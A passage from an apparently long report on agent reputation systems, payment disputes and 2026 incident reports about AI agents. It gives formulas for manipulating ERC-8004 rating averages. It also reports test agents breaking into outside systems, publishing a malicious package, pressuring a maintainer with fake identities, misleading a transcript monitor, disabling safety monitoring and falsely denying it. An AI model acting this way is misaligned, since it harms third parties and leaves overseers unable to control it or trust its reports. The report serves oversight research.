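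Some failures also come from the interaction between agents, so no single organisation's controls can cover them. Suppose the shop's agent and a seller's agent run on different companies' models and settle a false claim at the expense of the courier's insurer. Both developers receive the same polite emails, but each can read the reasoning of only one agent. If one agent knows that the chain is intact and the other accepts every claim under $50, only the first agent's developer has evidence of fraud, while the other developer sees an agent following its owner's refund policy.

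## Reputation and complaint systems in service

A seller who receives an email from the repair shop's agent cannot read the agent's logs, but could look up how other people have rated it. A public system for such ratings has existed since January 2026, when a standard called ERC-8004 came into use on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep together so that no single company can alter or delete its entries. Anyone can register an AI agent there, and almost anyone can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026, and concluded that an agent could not rely on these ratings when deciding whom to trust.

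### How ERC-8004 records ratings

ERC-8004 consists of three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry holds the ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

To rate an agent, a reviewer submits a number and can add two tags that explain what it measures, such as "uptime". They can also link to a file with more detail, including proof that they paid the agent, but the registry does not require or check this proof. The registry rejects ratings only from the agent's registered owner and operators. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but the original stays on the ledger.

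Software that consults the registry can request the average rating from reviewers it chooses, but the registry does not calculate an official score. According to the standard, an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Its designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not exist yet.

Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* had stricter feedback rules. The first, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), proposed that an agent should authorise a customer to leave feedback when it accepts the customer's task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version in service has neither rule. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from rating an agent, but its owner could still have authorised fake customers.

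### Empty registrations and linked reviewers

By 13 May 2026, people and companies had registered more than 170,000 agents on the three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
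| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a manipulated rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never had a link to a file, and 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total. Some owners may have reserved a name for later, but those who added a link after registering usually did so within a day. The shares with a valid file probably overstate the shares of working agents, since Xiong and colleagues counted the services that files listed, whether or not they worked.

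Xiong and colleagues looked for false reviewers by tracing who funded the reviewers' blockchain accounts. A new account cannot post a rating until someone sends it enough currency to pay the transaction fee. The researchers looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account.

This test can be wrong in both directions. A company that pays its customers' fees could be the first funder of many honest reviewers. The test also excluded accounts funded by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), so it would have missed a suspicious group of 80 accounts on Base that one operator had funded this way. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

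The behaviour of the flagged accounts makes coordination more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts that shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of the scores these accounts gave were exactly 70.

The flagged ratings may not all have been fraudulent. When an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised its average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Someone running an automatic rating service might produce this pattern without meaning to deceive anyone, although ratings from twenty accounts controlled by one person still represent only one opinion.

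### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and found that the registry met none.

*Commensurability* means that the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. Without it, an average rating has no clear meaning. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. On Base, 730 of the ratings above 100 were revenue figures.

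*Robustness* means that a few hostile reviewers cannot move the score very far. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ and calculates a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of:

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

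Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack, but an attacker could still add several top ratings. The number needed to raise the average to τ is:

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

If the repair shop's agent had 20 ratings averaging 80, another 20 ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90 and cost about five cents at the median fee on Base. The attack is even easier for most agents because they have so few ratings. Among ratings on a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one top rating to reach an average of 90.

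*Groundedness* means that each rating comes from a real interaction. Around 99% of ratings on Ethereum and Base, and practically all of those on BNB Smart Chain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers could have been real customers who did not attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent anyone a digital-dollar transfer of the kind used by x402, a payment system for software. Others may have paid in a different way or used a free service, but this probably doesn't explain most of the missing payments.

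*Economic soundness* means that manipulating a score costs more than the manipulator can gain. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues show that the registry would be unsafe for large orders. They did not try to establish whether false ratings had cost anyone money, and $0.70 is a small amount to steal, so their results are not evidence that the registry has already caused large losses.

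### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend some simple repairs, including a standard test of whether an agent is active, a fixed scale for each tag, and a limit on how much any reviewer can influence a score. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also suggest replacing the average with a median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half of the ratings. A median would limit the effect of a single extreme rating, but flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base, so the median there would mostly reflect their opinions.

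The other repairs concern the reviewers. The registry could treat all accounts with the same funder as one reviewer, require evidence of a payment or task, and make influence more expensive, for example by confiscating the deposits of reviewers who post false ratings. Xiong and colleagues have not tested these changes, and cheats would adapt to them. An agent's owner could fund each false reviewer from a different source. The owner could also have those reviewers pay the agent, then return the money to them and repeat the process. Passing $100 around ten times would create $1,000 of apparent business for little more than the transaction fees. If a marketplace kept a 5% commission on each payment, those ten payments would cost the owner $50 in commission.

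*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a different defence, based on how much credit agents extend to one another. A cheat can create any number of false identities without increasing the total credit that honest agents extend to the cheat's part of the network. Like the payment-based ratings that Ramji and colleagues tested, the defence protects agents only if they already have some trustworthy connections.

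### What a reputation is worth on eBay

Ratings among human traders have a much better record. On the auction site eBay, only the buyer and seller in a completed auction can rate each other. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on whether such ratings matter. The seller was an established dealer in vintage postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared pairs of similar lots, then sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names.

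The dealer provided the same service under every name, so buyers had no other obvious reason to prefer one seller. Across 198 pairs, he sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%. Some of the difference may come from old customers who remembered the dealer. These customers placed 24% of the bids on lots under his own name and 11% on the others, counting each bidder once per lot.

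At the median price of $14.99, the premium is about $1.21 per sale. If the dealer values each sale at 99% of the one before, the premium is worth about $120 over all his future sales. That is enough to deter him from keeping the money for one lot without sending the postcards, but not from taking payment for dozens of lots and disappearing before the complaints arrive. He would lose customers as well as the premium, so the deterrent is somewhat larger than $120.

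A second experiment tested whether bad ratings hurt new sellers. The researchers used false buyer accounts to buy from three of the new sellers and give them one or two negative ratings, then offered 35 more pairs of lots. Sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, a difference too small to mean much. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score next to each lot and never opened the detailed record.

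Those buyers ignored useful evidence. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those who also had one negative or neutral rating received another on 2.5% of their later sales, while those with a clean record received one on 0.71%. An AI agent could easily read a seller's whole record before every purchase, which might make reputation a stronger deterrent than it was with human buyers. However, the buyers in *Agent Bazaar* used ratings inconsistently, so agents may need explicit instructions to do this.

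### When almost every rating is good

Sellers on eBay received negative feedback on only 1% of sales. Buyers' average ratings of sellers also rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces (Filippas, Horton and Golden, *Reputation Inflation*, 2022). Buyers may have become more satisfied, for example because the marketplaces improved. But if they started giving higher ratings for the same service, a good rating is now weaker evidence of a seller's quality than it used to be.

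Suppose honest agents receive top marks on 98% of their orders and dishonest ones on 90%. A top mark then multiplies the odds that an agent is dishonest by only 0.92, while a lower mark multiplies them by five. Most of the information is in the rare complaints, which an average hides, so a register of agents should make complaints easy to find.

### The market for fake reviews

Requiring a purchase makes false ratings more expensive but does not eliminate them. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied sellers on Amazon who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, left a five-star review and then got a refund from the seller through PayPal. Because the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review as a "Verified Purchase". About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24.

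The researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day each, although people often belonged to several groups. Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products over nine months. The team then tracked the products' reviews and sales on Amazon.

The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled after recruitment began, and average ratings rose for two to four weeks. Sales rose too, but sellers often cut prices or advertised at the same time. To separate these effects, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted unusually many reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period behaved much like the others but did not get the usual boost in ratings. By comparing the two groups, they found that the fake reviews significantly increased sales.

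After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for new products. Many customers had evidently expected something better, which suggests that the fake reviews were not just a fairly harmless way for good new products to attract their first customers.

Amazon deleted around half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then, the sellers had made most of the extra sales. Facebook also deleted some of the groups, but new ones soon replaced them. The study covers only sellers who recruited in groups that outsiders could find, and Amazon may have become faster at deleting reviews since 2020. Still, it shows that a platform's power to remove false ratings deters few people if they can profit before the platform acts.

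Fake reviews on Amazon still cost far more than those on the blockchain registry. The seller's main cost is the product. If it costs $10 to make and deliver, a review costs about 3,700 times as much as a rating on Base. Sellers also wanted reviewers in the United States with an existing Amazon account and a history of reviews. Such accounts are harder to produce in bulk than blockchain accounts.

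### Payment-card disputes

Payment cards have a complaint system in which money is at stake. According to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, a Mastercard report forecasts that disputes will grow by 24% between 2025 and 2028, to 324 million a year.

A cardholder who does not recognise a charge, or who never received the goods, reports the problem to the bank that issued the card. Visa tells cardholders with questions about a transaction to contact that bank. If the bank decides that the complaint meets the card network's rules, it can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback, and the seller usually bears the loss. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery receipt. If the cardholder's bank and the seller's bank still disagree, the card network can make the final decision.

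This resembles the law merchant in Milgrom and colleagues' model, except that the banks can move the money themselves. Visa and Mastercard also track how often each seller's customers dispute a charge. A seller with too many disputes can face extra fees and may eventually lose the ability to accept cards.

Each dispute also gives the banks and the network a label for training fraud detectors. Such labels made the largest difference in the BIS experiment on money laundering. Card networks get a steady supply of them because cardholders file disputes to get their money back.

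The labels can be wrong, because cardholders can lie. Justt's *The Chargeback Liability Gap* uses the terms "first-party misuse" and "friendly fraud" for cardholders disputing their own legitimate purchases. The repair shop agent's false dispute over $900 worth of wheels is an example. If the seller has no proof of delivery, it may lose both the wheels and the money. The network then has a false label against an honest seller, and a detector trained on that label could learn to flag the wrong party.

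Sellers also cannot open disputes against buyers, only answer them, so the 300 sellers who each paid the repair shop a false $4 refund have nowhere to report it. The threat of a dispute may even make them more willing to pay, because losing one would probably cost a seller more than $4 in fees and time, and it would worsen the seller's record with the network.

### Disputes over agents' purchases

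Agents' purchases can lead to a new kind of dispute, in which the owner authorised the agent but may not have wanted what it bought. Suppose the owner asks for four chains and the agent orders forty. No thief used the card, and the seller delivered what the agent ordered. Justt, which sells dispute services, argues that banks will need evidence of what the cardholder intended and whether the agent exceeded it.

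Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that, for now, the ordinary rules for online purchases mostly apply. The seller pays unless it wins the dispute or used a form of authentication that shifts liability for fraud to the cardholder's bank. Chargeflow also reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider but set no procedure for disputes about agents. Under such a rule, the repair shop's owner would probably have to pay for the forty chains.

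American Express is more generous and has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. That protects the agent's owner, but Chargeflow notes that American Express has not said how it will treat the seller. No card rule makes the agent's provider liable, even though the provider may be best placed to fix the fault.

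The networks are also collecting better evidence. Visa describes a system that links each agent's payment to a verified user and their explicit instruction. If the instruction was "four chains" and the purchase doesn't match, the bank can quickly see that the agent made a mistake. The system would help less with a vaguer instruction, such as "keep the shelves stocked". Mastercard issues payment tokens for agents, which should help banks recognise agents' purchases. Without such a marker, a network could not tell whether an increase in disputes came from faulty agents, stolen cards or dishonest owners.

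It is too early to know how often people will dispute agents' purchases. The Paypers reports that what Mastercard and the bank Santander called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework took place only in March 2026. Warnings of a wave of disputes come largely from companies that sell dispute services, which have a reason to emphasise the danger. The law is also unsettled. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom was written for agents' purchases.

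### Why some systems work better

The rating and complaint systems differ most in what a false report costs and who can act against the people who make them:

| System | Who can report | Main cost of a false report | Who can exclude cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Anyone except the agent's registered owner and operators | A transaction fee, typically under six cents | Nobody, though users can ignore reviewers |
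| eBay | The buyer and seller in a completed auction | A purchase through a separate account | eBay |
| Amazon | Customers, with a mark for verified purchases | The product and a credible account | Amazon |
| Payment cards | The cardholder who paid | A real charge to an account at a bank that knows the customer | Banks and card networks |

These systems also differ in age, size and the amounts of money involved, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributes. But the features seem to depend on one another. Amazon's fake reviewers had made real purchases, so proof of a transaction was not enough without someone to remove those reviewers quickly. Excluding cheats achieves little if they can return under a new name for a few cents, so a new identity must cost more than that or, with identity binding, be traceable to a legal person.

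All three systems that work reasonably well also have a central operator. Many separate people submit the reports, but eBay, Amazon, or the banks and card networks decide whose reports count and who may stay. ERC-8004 was designed to avoid depending on such an operator. It left those decisions to services that did not yet exist, and people flooded the registry with ratings before any were available.

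Requiring proof of a transaction excludes people who were harmed without buying anything. The pedestrian injured by the repair shop's uncertified brake pads has no purchase to rate on eBay and no card charge to dispute. They could post a complaint on ERC-8004, but it would look no different from a false one.

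## Incident reports: who noticed, and how soon

Ratings and card disputes begin with someone who knows that something has gone wrong. In several of the best-documented cases from 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems and the organisations affected learned of it only when the agent's developer told them. These are the main cases with public dates:

| Case | When the agent acted | When someone noticed | Who noticed, and from what | When those affected heard |
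|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, from records of past runs | 10 September |
| Anthropic agent that published a malicious software package | April or later | About an hour later, then 24 July | The software repository, from the package; then Anthropic, from test transcripts | From 27 July |
| Two more break-ins by Anthropic agents | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic, from test transcripts | From 27 July |
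| An earlier break-in by an Anthropic agent | January | August | Anthropic, from transcripts that its first search missed | By September |
| Agents in a British government test | 25–28 July | 28 July at the latest | The testers, from network traffic; strangers, from the code | By 4 August |
| Agent inside Meta | March | About two hours later | Unclear | Unclear |

All the agents except Meta's were in tests or training and lacked some of the safeguards applied to released models. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary agents break into systems, but they show how long a break-in can go unnoticed.

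### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

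So OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It emailed its warning to an address for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

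The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for national cyber security, published a notice on 24 July about a different break-in by OpenAI's agents. By then the Medicare breach was five weeks old, but the directorate did not hear about it until 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

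OpenAI could also see more of the episode than any one agency. Each agency had at most traces of the agent's activity on its own systems, while OpenAI had a record of where the agent went next. Before it turned to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

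### Long waits and short searches

The break-in that worried the directorate in July was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and the disclosure led, directly or indirectly, to the discovery of five other incidents. Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own security tests on 23 July and found three break-ins the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face break-in.

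The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases dated from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before a search that took about a day. Anthropic had the evidence throughout. Most of the delay in these cases occurred because nobody was looking, and better detection software would have made little difference unless someone had run it. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

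Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which belonged to the three incidents. It missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

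The first search therefore had a recall of at most 75%, counted by incident. Its recall could be lower, because the wider search would also miss any harm that left none of the signs it looked for. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts in the wider search.

### Noticing without knowing who did it

In one of the Anthropic cases, an outside system acted at least weeks, and possibly months, before Anthropic noticed anything. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed and run it, and the agent had obtained credentials that let it into a security company's systems.

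PyPI could judge the package without knowing anything about the agent or its instructions. But removing the package did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which connected the package to the agent only when it read its own transcripts in July. The security company needed someone to make that connection, because removing the package did nothing about the credentials the agent had already taken.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably, and the classifier that checks Claude Code's tool calls would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI case. The agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as not real.

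That finding weakens the usual argument for monitoring by developers, which is that only they can read an agent's reasoning. Here the reasoning misled the monitor, while PyPI's systems removed the package using only the package itself as evidence. This is a single case, and PyPI's systems presumably miss some packages too, but it supports combining monitors that use different evidence.

Outsiders also responded well in the British case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer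 refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The outsiders were probably at least as quick to notice. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so it must still have been running.

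The outsiders could tell that the code was bad, but the fake identities hid its source. AISI had the agents' logs, so it could trace the accounts to its own test and look for similar behaviour in the other runs. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to warn the users the agent had contacted. AISI found that the outcome had sometimes depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and it does not expect such vigilance to stop a more capable agent reliably.

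Attribution was harder still because agents shared accounts. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. A GitHub username therefore did not identify a single agent instance, and only someone with the logs of several runs could work out which instance had done what.

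Neither PyPI nor the maintainer prevented all the agents' activity, and even quick detection left time for harm. The package did its damage within an hour. The Meta agent that Srikumar and Nguyen describe went unnoticed for two hours, which is short compared with most of the other cases but long for a data leak. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI has since introduced more monitoring and tighter controls, according to its October follow-up (AISI, 2026).

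### Telling people before the investigation ends

Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday, although it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

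A quick report can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had dismissed good evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

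But that mistake probably made little difference to the victims. A company whose credentials have leaked needs to know which ones leaked and when, so that it can replace them. It can wait to learn why the agent took them, so a developer that holds back the warning until it has an explanation leaves the victim exposed for no good reason. Warning people too early can also do some harm, since a victim may spend days on a false alarm, but the developer can say how certain it is.

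Notification also depends on whether the developer can identify and reach the victim. OpenAI knew which government's portal its agent had entered, while Anthropic had to trace organisations from the transcripts and then get someone to answer. Notification would be harder if many victims had each lost a small amount, such as 300 sellers of bicycle parts who had each lost $4.

### The cases nobody has published

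The public record depends heavily on what developers look for and choose to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most from May or June. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly.

Developers have a reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet, but they may also gain from publishing dramatic ones. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off new models' power. Records from Services Australia, GitHub and other victims make it very unlikely that anyone invented the incidents. It is more reasonable to suspect that the published cases are disproportionately dramatic. A break-in at a government portal makes news, but nobody would write a report about an agent that lied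 about a scratched bicycle part.

Developers also have their best records from tests. Anthropic could search whole transcripts of its own tests, but its records of customers' agents are more fragmented. Misconduct by those agents would be harder to find by searching, so its absence from the table is not evidence that they behave better.

Victims' own records could fill part of this gap, but only if the victims notice the break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected theirs, and Services Australia seems to have learned of its break-in from OpenAI. Three victims are too few for a firm conclusion, because even if victims noticed half of all such break-ins, there would be a one in eight chance that none of these three did. A victim who did notice might take the agent for a human hacker, fix the weakness and never tell an AI company.

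The delays in the table are probably shorter than those across all incidents, because an incident enters the record only after someone finds it. If an agent broke into a system in September 2026 and its developer took eight months to notice, as may have happened with Anthropic's January case, nobody would hear about it until May 2027.

Outside investigators can check some of what developers report. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face case, according to Redwood Research (2026). But METR (2026) notes that OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and that OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI detected it.

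Hugging Face also published its own technical account. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), which matched OpenAI's description of agents looking for answers to a test. A victim's account is useful because the victim has different records and no reason to excuse the agent. The damage may also extend beyond the most publicised victim. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, mentions four more public services that the agent entered during the same test.

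Public databases of incidents add less, because they mostly collect what others have reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives 26 July as the date the AISI agents started, a day later than AISI does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unsanctioned actions, leaving out AISI's tenth only because it involved an OpenAI model. AISI has also searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

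An agent can also interfere with the record. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI discovered both cases, but a successful attempt would be among the least likely to appear in any table of incidents.

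These gaps make it impossible to say what share of incidents developers, victims or outsiders notice first, but they matter less for the dates within each case. For example, OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on 10 September regardless of how many other incidents remain hidden, and the tabled documents let anyone check that date against the agency's own records.

### Deadlines for reporting

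Two American states have passed laws limiting how long AI developers may wait to report an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Because that is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

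A 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare case by 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. If Services Australia had heard at the same time, the total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 69 or 57 days, respectively. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

The laws may not have applied to it. California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which are mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, if this makes a catastrophe more likely. Retrieving non-public statistics from a government portal doesn't obviously qualify, and neither do Anthropic's break-ins. The reports also go to the state, not the victim. A company in Australia, or one whose scanner ran a malicious package, would still depend on the developer's goodwill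 or on other laws about data breaches.

A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also gives the developer a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily reviewed their old transcripts and faced months of criticism as a result. A less careful company could leave its transcripts unread and have nothing to report. The law could remove that advantage by also requiring developers to search their records at regular intervals, which would shorten the longest part of the delay in most of these cases.

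## Proposals for agent infrastructure and mixed designs

A reporting deadline helps a victim only if the developer can tell that its model was involved. A seller who receives a false refund email from an agent usually can't identify the agent, its model or its owner, and a developer that receives no complaint has little reason to investigate. Researchers have therefore proposed shared systems that would let counterparties identify agents, report them and undo some of the damage.

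The earliest proposals were about cooperation. Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf described a communication system for software agents in 1988, the same year that Miller and Drexler described computing markets. Proposals for holding agents to account came much later. In 2024, Alan Chan and two groups of co-authors proposed IDs for AI systems and other ways for selected parties to see how people use agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, published by Chan and colleagues in 2025, adds tools for guiding how agents interact and for repairing harm.

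### Six kinds of agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world. Training an agent is like giving someone driving lessons, while infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They describe nine kinds, six of which are most directly relevant to monitoring.

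Identity binding means checking who a person or company is, then attaching that identity to an agent or its actions. Banks already check their customers' identities. Attaching an identity is harder, because a dishonest user can strip it from a message's metadata, and linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible. Online platforms have the best reason to attempt identity binding. A fraudster took millions of dollars from the music service Spotify by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them, and identity binding would have made those accounts harder to set up. But it would also make it harder to stay anonymous, which whistleblowers may have good reason to do.

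Certification lets someone vouch for an agent, for example by stating which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a deal. A seller might pay refunds automatically only to agents whose owners review each claim. But certifiers can be careless: TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from it.

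An agent ID is a unique identifier for one agent instance, and it can carry the instance's certificates and a link to its owner. An investigator could use the ID to tell that dealings with several sellers involved the same instance. Criminals could also use it to learn which sites a wealthy owner's agent visits, then plant hidden instructions there.

An agent channel gives software a separate entrance to a website or service. If a malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, a parts seller could close that entrance and keep serving people. The seller would have to give agents a reason to use the channel, for example by letting them send more requests per minute. In 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that this would get harder as agents learned to use ordinary web pages, because they would have less need for a separate channel.

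Incident reporting systems would let both agents and people report harm. They matter most for open-weight models that owners run themselves, because a counterparty's report may be the only evidence anyone else sees. But agents can also write thousands of convincing false reports, so these systems would need a way to check who is reporting.

Rollbacks cancel or reverse an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Two owners could also agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Sellers may resist rollbacks because they cannot plan their stock if buyers keep undoing orders. Owners may also supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to reverse. Rollbacks also cannot undo physical harm, such as a pedestrian's injury caused by the repair shop's uncertified brake pads.

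| Infrastructure | What it gives central monitors | What it gives counterparties | Useful before wide adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | A person or company to hold responsible | Someone to claim compensation from | Yes, on a platform that requires it |
| Certification | A record of which agents have which safeguards | A reason to trust or refuse a stranger | Yes, if the counterparty trusts the certifier |
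| Agent IDs | A way to connect an agent's actions on different sites | A way to recognise a returning agent | Hardly, because others must recognise the IDs |
| Agent channels | Separate records of agents' traffic | A way to shut out agents but not people | Only for the site that has one |
| Incident reports | Evidence of harm that logs leave out | Somewhere to complain | Partly, since a single report can reveal a fault |
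| Rollbacks | A way to limit damage during an investigation | A way to reverse a fraudulent deal | Yes |

Chan and colleagues say that agent IDs depend on wide adoption and that rollbacks are useful immediately. The other answers in the last column are inferences from how each system works. The answers suggest that protection against thinly spread harm will probably arrive last. The tools that work early can help with the $900 dispute over wheels, which one seller and one bank can settle, but connecting 300 false claims of $4 requires an ID that most of the 300 sellers recognise.

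### A traceable pseudonym, step by step

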